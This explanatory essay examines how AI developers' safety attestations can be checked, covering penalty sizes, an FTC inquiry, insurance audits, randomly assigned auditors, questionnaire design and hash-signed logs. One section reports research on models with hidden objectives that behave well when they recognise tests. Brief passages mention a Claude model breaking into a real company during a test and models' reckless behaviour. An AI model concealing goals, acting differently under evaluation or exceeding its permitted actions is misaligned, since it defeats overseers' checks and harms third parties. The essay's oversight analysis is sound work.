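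Suppose a false safety statement let a company of that size release a model one week early, and this raised the week's revenue by 1%, or $13 million. If the company kept 15% of that as profit, which was Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter, it would gain $1.9 million. That is more than the maximum fine for one violation, so the company would profit from the false statement even if it was certain to pay that fine.

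The table shows how likely detection would have to be for different penalties to deter a gain of $13 million.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Can't deter it |
| New York's RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Can't deter it |
| RAISE Act before its amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | 43% |
| 10% of the cost of a $1 billion training run | $100 million | 13% |
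| EU, 3% of $5.6 billion turnover | $168 million | 8% |
| EU, 3% of $68 billion turnover | $2 billion | 0.6% |

New York's maximum fines were originally ten times as high, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

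The EU's fines are the only ones in force that look big enough to deter companies, and even they lag behind a fast-growing company's revenue, because the AI Act bases the cap on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so its turnover for the year might have been around $5.6 billion. At its 2026 pace, annual turnover would be $68 billion. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine at the cap would be $8.4 million based on the 2025 turnover, too little to deter a $13 million gain, but about $100 million based on the higher turnover, which would be enough.

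Prosecutors can allege more than one violation, but at a 5% chance of detection, it would take about 260 violations under SB 53 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain. Raising the penalty cap would be simpler. Anthropic could pay a fine large enough to deter it, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, unlike small firms for which an adequate penalty would exceed everything they own.

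Legislators could also make false statements more likely to be detected. SB 53 tries to do this by protecting employees who report problems. Morrison Foerster notes that developers must tell staff who work on safety incidents about their rights, and that whistleblowers are entitled to monthly updates on any investigation. These protections could matter more than the fine, because an employee may know that a statement is false long before an incident reveals it.

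Penalties can also come from outside AI law. Investors can sue a company that sells shares to the public over false statements in its prospectus, and the damages can be much larger than $1 million. This gives a developer a reason to be accurate about risks that would affect its share price, but not necessarily about harm to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

### The FTC's inquiry

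The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which settled with TRUSTe over yearly checks that TRUSTe had missed, doesn't need an AI law to pursue false safety claims because it can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers. It began investigating AI developers in the summer of 2026 (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

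By mid-October the FTC had sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. It doesn't appear to have announced any findings or charges by early December.

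The requests could let the FTC compare what each company told the public with its internal records of safeguards and incidents. Outside researchers can't do that, and California's attorney general got little when he tried. If the FTC succeeds, developers will have to assume somebody may eventually check their claims, even if this inquiry ends without a penalty.

But an investigation encourages honest statements only if companies that lie are more likely to be punished than companies that don't. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi writes that the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The FTC may instead have started with a company that had disclosed serious incidents. Either way, developers might conclude that disclosing problems or annoying the government attracts investigators, which would give them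 a reason to disclose less.

The inquiry also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). Examining an evaluator's independence is reasonable, since a weak outside review can mislead the public as much as a company's own claims. But the inquiry could also discourage small non-profits from doing evaluations, because a 50-page demand for documents burdens them much more than it burdens a company with billions in revenue.

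### Auditing before a sale or after a claim

Insurers rarely check answers before selling a policy. Panda, Woods and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters for *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019). Eight used application forms, seven phoned applicants, three used external audits and only one used on-site audits.

Aron Laszka, Emmanouil Panaousis and Jens Grossklags modelled checks of this kind in *Cyber-Insurance as a Signaling Game* (2018). In their model, a client knows how much it has invested in security but can report any level of investment. The insurer knows how common each level is among clients, but must pay for an audit to learn a particular client's true level. It tries to deter false reports with as few audits as possible.

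How well audits deter false claims depends heavily on the penalty for failing one. Suppose a firm can get a $908 discount by claiming to have a firewall. If the insurer audits half of all applicants but only charges liars the normal price, lying is still worthwhile, because a liar either gets the discount or pays what it would have paid anyway. If liars also pay a $5,000 penalty, auditing about 15% of applicants is enough to deter lying. But for 1,000 firms, that means 154 audits costing $5,000 each, which would use up 28% of the premiums.

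Panda and colleagues, who include Laszka and Panaousis, instead model an insurer that grants the discount without checking and decides whether to audit only after a breach. If the audit shows that the firm lied, the insurer refuses to pay. Let d be the discount, β the yearly chance of a breach without the control, l the loss and θ the share of claims that the insurer audits. For a firm that cares only about its average costs, lying doesn't pay if:

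θ × β × l > d, or equivalently θ > d ÷ (β × l)

The paper takes its figures from insurers' price filings in California and a dataset of more than 12,000 cyber incidents. The premium is $3,630, the largest discount is 25% (the $908 above), a breach costs $170,000 and the yearly chance of one is 1.5%. A firm that lied to get the discount and always had its claims audited would lose $2,550 a year on average, so auditing 36% of claims is enough to deter lying for the largest discount, and 7% is enough for a 5% discount. Firms that dislike risk, as most buyers of insurance presumably do, would be deterred by fewer audits.

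Checking only firms that file claims is far cheaper than checking firms in advance. The paper assumes that a firewall reduces the chance of a breach by 80%, so 1,000 honest firms would have about three breaches a year and the insurer would do about one audit. These checks can deter lying because a firm caught lying has its claim refused, a penalty almost 200 times as large as the discount.

The difficulty is getting the insurer to carry out the audits. Once a firm has made a claim, an audit pays for itself only if:

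probability that the firm lied × l > cost of the audit

If an audit costs $5,000, the insurer should investigate when it thinks the chance of a lie is above 2.9%. If an audit costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 59%. If every firm were honest, audits would waste money, so the insurer would stop doing them and lying would become profitable again. Some firms therefore lie in equilibrium. If firms with the control are common enough, the insurer never audits, and every firm without the control claims the discount.

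In Panda and colleagues' model, a $100,000 audit reaches that point when 41% of firms have the control. This figure is probably too low, because the model leaves out the breach itself as evidence that a firm lacks the control. Firms without a firewall are five times as likely to have a breach, so they make up a larger share of claimants than of applicants. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 78%.

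In the paper's simulations, the best strategy also beats never auditing by up to 98% of a year's premium. If that is the average gain per policy, it can't be right, because an insurer that refused every claim from an unprotected firm would save at most $2,550 a year, or 70% of the premium.

An insurer could escape the problem by committing to audit a fixed share of claims, whether or not each audit is worthwhile. It might do this to build a reputation, a motive that a model of a single encounter leaves out. In 2019 Panda and colleagues knew of only one insurer that had refused a cyber claim because the client hadn't followed the security practices it had reported. Travelers sued ICS three years later, and the suit was probably worth more for deterring false answers than for the $1 million it saved.

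Auditing after incidents is much less promising for severe AI risks, because a developer that lies will almost never be penalized. Suppose a developer with $500 million of cover can save $1 million a year by lying about a safeguard against a catastrophe that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. Losing that cover would cost it $50,000 a year on average, so lying would still save it money even if the insurer audited every insurance claim. Refusing to pay could also leave victims who had no part in the lie without compensation. Attestations about such risks therefore have to be checked before an incident.

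### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors can have reasons to be lenient too. *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer* (Woods, 2019) cites criticism of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products, for encouraging vendors to seek out the most lenient evaluator. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Half the plants kept the existing arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the rest and paid those auditors a fixed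 fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth.

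Random assignment makes this experiment much stronger evidence than most research on attestations. It shows that auditors who were lying could become mostly honest within two years without any increase in the maximum fine for polluters. The researchers introduced several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

Today's AI evaluations resemble Gujarat's old system because developers decide which evaluators get access and what they can see. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of the tests. But there are only a few developers and a few capable evaluators, so many evaluators will have worked for a developer or hope to.

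An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The final law left out the audit requirement. Waiting made some sense, because a mandate without enough qualified auditors might have produced reports like the old ones from Gujarat.

AI auditors also lack an agreed test method. A technician rechecking a chimney can measure the same gas in the same way, but two teams may competently test a model for dangerous abilities using different prompts and tools. A regulator could still detect an auditor who invented results, but it would have more trouble telling whether an auditor had been lenient or honestly disagreed.

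### Better questions

A regulator or insurer that can't afford audits can still improve its attestation form. Marsh McLennan found that after nearly all firms had started answering yes when asked whether they used a control, asking how widely they used it could still distinguish between them. The questions below apply the same idea to AI.

| Yes-or-no question | More informative question |
|---|---|
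| Do you monitor AI agents during tests? | What share of last quarter's test runs did software review, and what share did a person read? |
| Are your test machines offline? | When did someone last try to reach the internet from one of them? Attach the log. |
| Do you test models before release? | Which version did you test, on what date, and what changed before release? |
| Do you fix reported flaws promptly? | How many reports were open at the end of each month, and how old was the oldest? |

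Suppose every firm monitors at least some of its AI agents, so all of them answer yes to the first question. A form that asked for percentages might get these answers instead:

| Share of runs monitored | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the firm is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 70% | 30% | 2.3 | 90% |
| 50–89% | 25% | 40% | 0.6 | 71% |
| Under 50% | 5% | 30% | 0.2 | 40% |

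(The last column assumes that 80% of all firms are safe.)

Firms can also inflate percentages, but asking for dates and logs makes this harder. A manager who wrongly ticks "yes" may be mistaken or may have read the question loosely, whereas attaching an invented log is fairly obvious fraud. Firms are also more likely to find honest mistakes when somebody has to look up the answer. For example, Anthropic believed its test machines were offline, and answering the second question in the table would have required someone to try the connection.

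In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI products. Each system would come with a file in a standard format that software can read and compare. The file would have to report at least one overall measure of fairness and one for subgroups, the energy the system uses, and where its training data came from. Each file would also have a version number, so customers could check whether it describes the current model.

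The version numbers are a good idea because attestations about AI can go out of date within weeks. But the proposal lets developers choose which fairness measures to report, so a developer could calculate ten and publish the two that look best. A standard format also doesn't ensure that the numbers are true. The three required subjects have little bearing on whether a model will hack into another company, so a safety regulator would need a different list.

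Detailed questions also have drawbacks. Long forms put customers off, and small firms may not keep the records needed to answer them. A firm can also improve the figures it reports without improving safety, for example by claiming 100% monitoring after running a cheap AI model over every test run for a cursory check. Insurers should therefore change some of the questions each year and check a few of the logs.

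### What insurers do about AI

In principle, insurers could ask questions, set prices and learn from claims for AI as they do for cybersecurity. So far, many seem more interested in avoiding the risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for any actual or alleged use of AI, to go in policies such as those that protect company directors.

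An insurer that excludes AI losses has little reason to ask about AI safeguards and no way to learn which answers predict losses. The penalty in Panda and colleagues' model is loss of cover, so it can't apply to a firm whose AI losses were never covered.

Some insurers cover AI failures. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, has offered guarantees on the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays when an AI product performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Both rely at least partly on testing the product, not only on the vendor's answers. This approach works much better for a medical image classifier with a measurable error rate than for a general-purpose model whose worst failures nobody has seen yet.

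A vendor's willingness to buy such a guarantee for its customers can be informative, as Grossman argued about warranties in general. Woods analysed ten security product warranties, which promise customers compensation after an attack. Woods also built a model in which voluntarily offering a warranty can separate good vendors from bad ones. Customers still have to read the terms, because a warranty with enough exclusions costs a bad vendor very little.

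For companies that only use AI, there appears to be no widely shared questionnaire comparable to Travelers' form on multi-factor authentication, and no insurer seems to have published a comparison of answers about AI safeguards with later AI claims. Insurers that started collecting answers now would need thousands of similar policies and several years of claims to make that comparison.

Insurers would also have to record who caused each loss. When Claude broke into a real company during a test, any resulting claim would most naturally have fallen under the victim's cyber policy. The insurer would have compared the loss with the victim's answers about its own passwords and backups, which would not have shown whether Anthropic's statements predicted it. To test that, insurers would need to note which AI system was involved and pool that information.

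### When the test can't support the claim

Everything so far assumes that an auditor could find out whether a safety claim is true. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that auditors can't do this for some of the most important claims, at least with the usual methods. Developers mostly test a model by giving it tasks and observing what it does. A model that has a hidden objective (a goal it pursues while concealing it) but behaves well whenever it is tested will produce the same results as a model without one.

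Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective. If each test had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, 50 clean tests would reduce the probability to about 0.03%. But if the model can recognise all 50 as tests, they could all miss the objective. In that case, the clean results would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability would still be 5%. Adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and neither would having an honest auditor repeat them.

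Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests good enough to show that a model has some ability, or to put limits on measurable problems such as bias, but not to support claims that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. A developer can therefore truthfully state that it tested for hidden objectives and found none, and a reader can easily take this as evidence that none exist.

Researchers compared the requirements of 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks with the access that outside evaluators usually have. None of the seven they examined most closely had requirements that fully matched what evaluators could check. Of those seven, they rated Singapore's testing scheme best, mainly because it breaks its principles down into specific tests, and SB 53 worst. These ratings depend on their reading of what each text implies. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties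 in SB 1047, but SB 53 has its own, much smaller civil penalties.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest giving evaluators access to a model's internal workings. One method is the linear probe, a simple statistical model trained to recognise a pattern, such as deception, in the model's internal activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If only one response in 1,000 were deceptive, though, about nine in ten flagged responses would still be honest. The probes were also trained on labelled examples of deception, which don't exist for kinds of deception nobody has discovered. They accept that these methods aren't yet enough on their own.

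The argument is correct for a model that conceals its objectives perfectly, but weaker for models that sometimes fail to conceal them, as current ones do. Anthropic found its models' reckless behaviour by reading transcripts of their actions, without looking inside the models. A clean record over millions of varied tasks, including real ones, is some evidence that a model has no dangerous tendencies, though much weaker evidence than a developer might want to claim.

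### Proving that nobody changed the record

Cryptographers use the word "attestation" for a statement that others can verify, unlike a company's unchecked statement. A developer can run a test log through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and publish the code. Changing even one character of the log would produce a different code, so an investigator who later receives the log can confirm that it is the same file. A digital signature can show who issued the log. Some chips can also sign a statement of which software is running on them.

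None of this proves that the log was accurate or complete when the developer made the code. If Anthropic had signed a file stating that its test machines had no internet access, the statement would have been false despite the valid signature. Similarly, a signed record of which program ran doesn't show that the program was safe.

But knowing that a record is unaltered can still make lying harder. A developer couldn't quietly rewrite its test results after an incident or backdate a safeguard. The method could also limit selective reporting. If a developer had to publish a code for its full list of 20 planned tests before running them, and reveal the list later, it couldn't report the best three and hide the rest. It could still run tests secretly beforehand, so this works best when an outsider controls access to the model or the computers.

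### A cheap filter and a basis for liability

Despite these problems, attestations can help a regulator decide which firms to inspect. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, of which 200 were unsafe, 80 firms admitted that they lacked a safeguard, and half of those were unsafe. Inspecting those 80 would find 40 unsafe firms, compared with about 16 if the regulator chose 80 firms at random.

Attestations can guide inspections only while firms are willing to answer no when asked whether they follow a safety practice. If the regulator inspects every firm that answers no and none that answer yes, firms will learn to answer yes. To prevent this, the regulator should inspect some of the firms that answer yes too, and treat firms that admit a gap and give a date for fixing it more leniently than firms that hide one.

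A signed statement is also useful after something goes wrong, because it can determine who pays for the damage even if it had no predictive value. Travelers would have had a much weaker case for cancelling ICS's policy without the form that ICS's president signed. The FTC can't show that a company deceived customers about its safeguards unless the company told them something about those safeguards.

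For that to work, the evidence must be preserved. SB 53 lets developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must describe and justify the redactions, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could then compare what the company published with what it knew.

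Liability also gives companies a reason to write statements too vague to be false, which SB 53 allows. A company can defend a promise to take "appropriate" precautions in almost any lawsuit, but readers learn almost nothing from it. Travelers avoids this problem by writing the questions itself, so an applicant has to say whether it requires multi-factor authentication for remote access.
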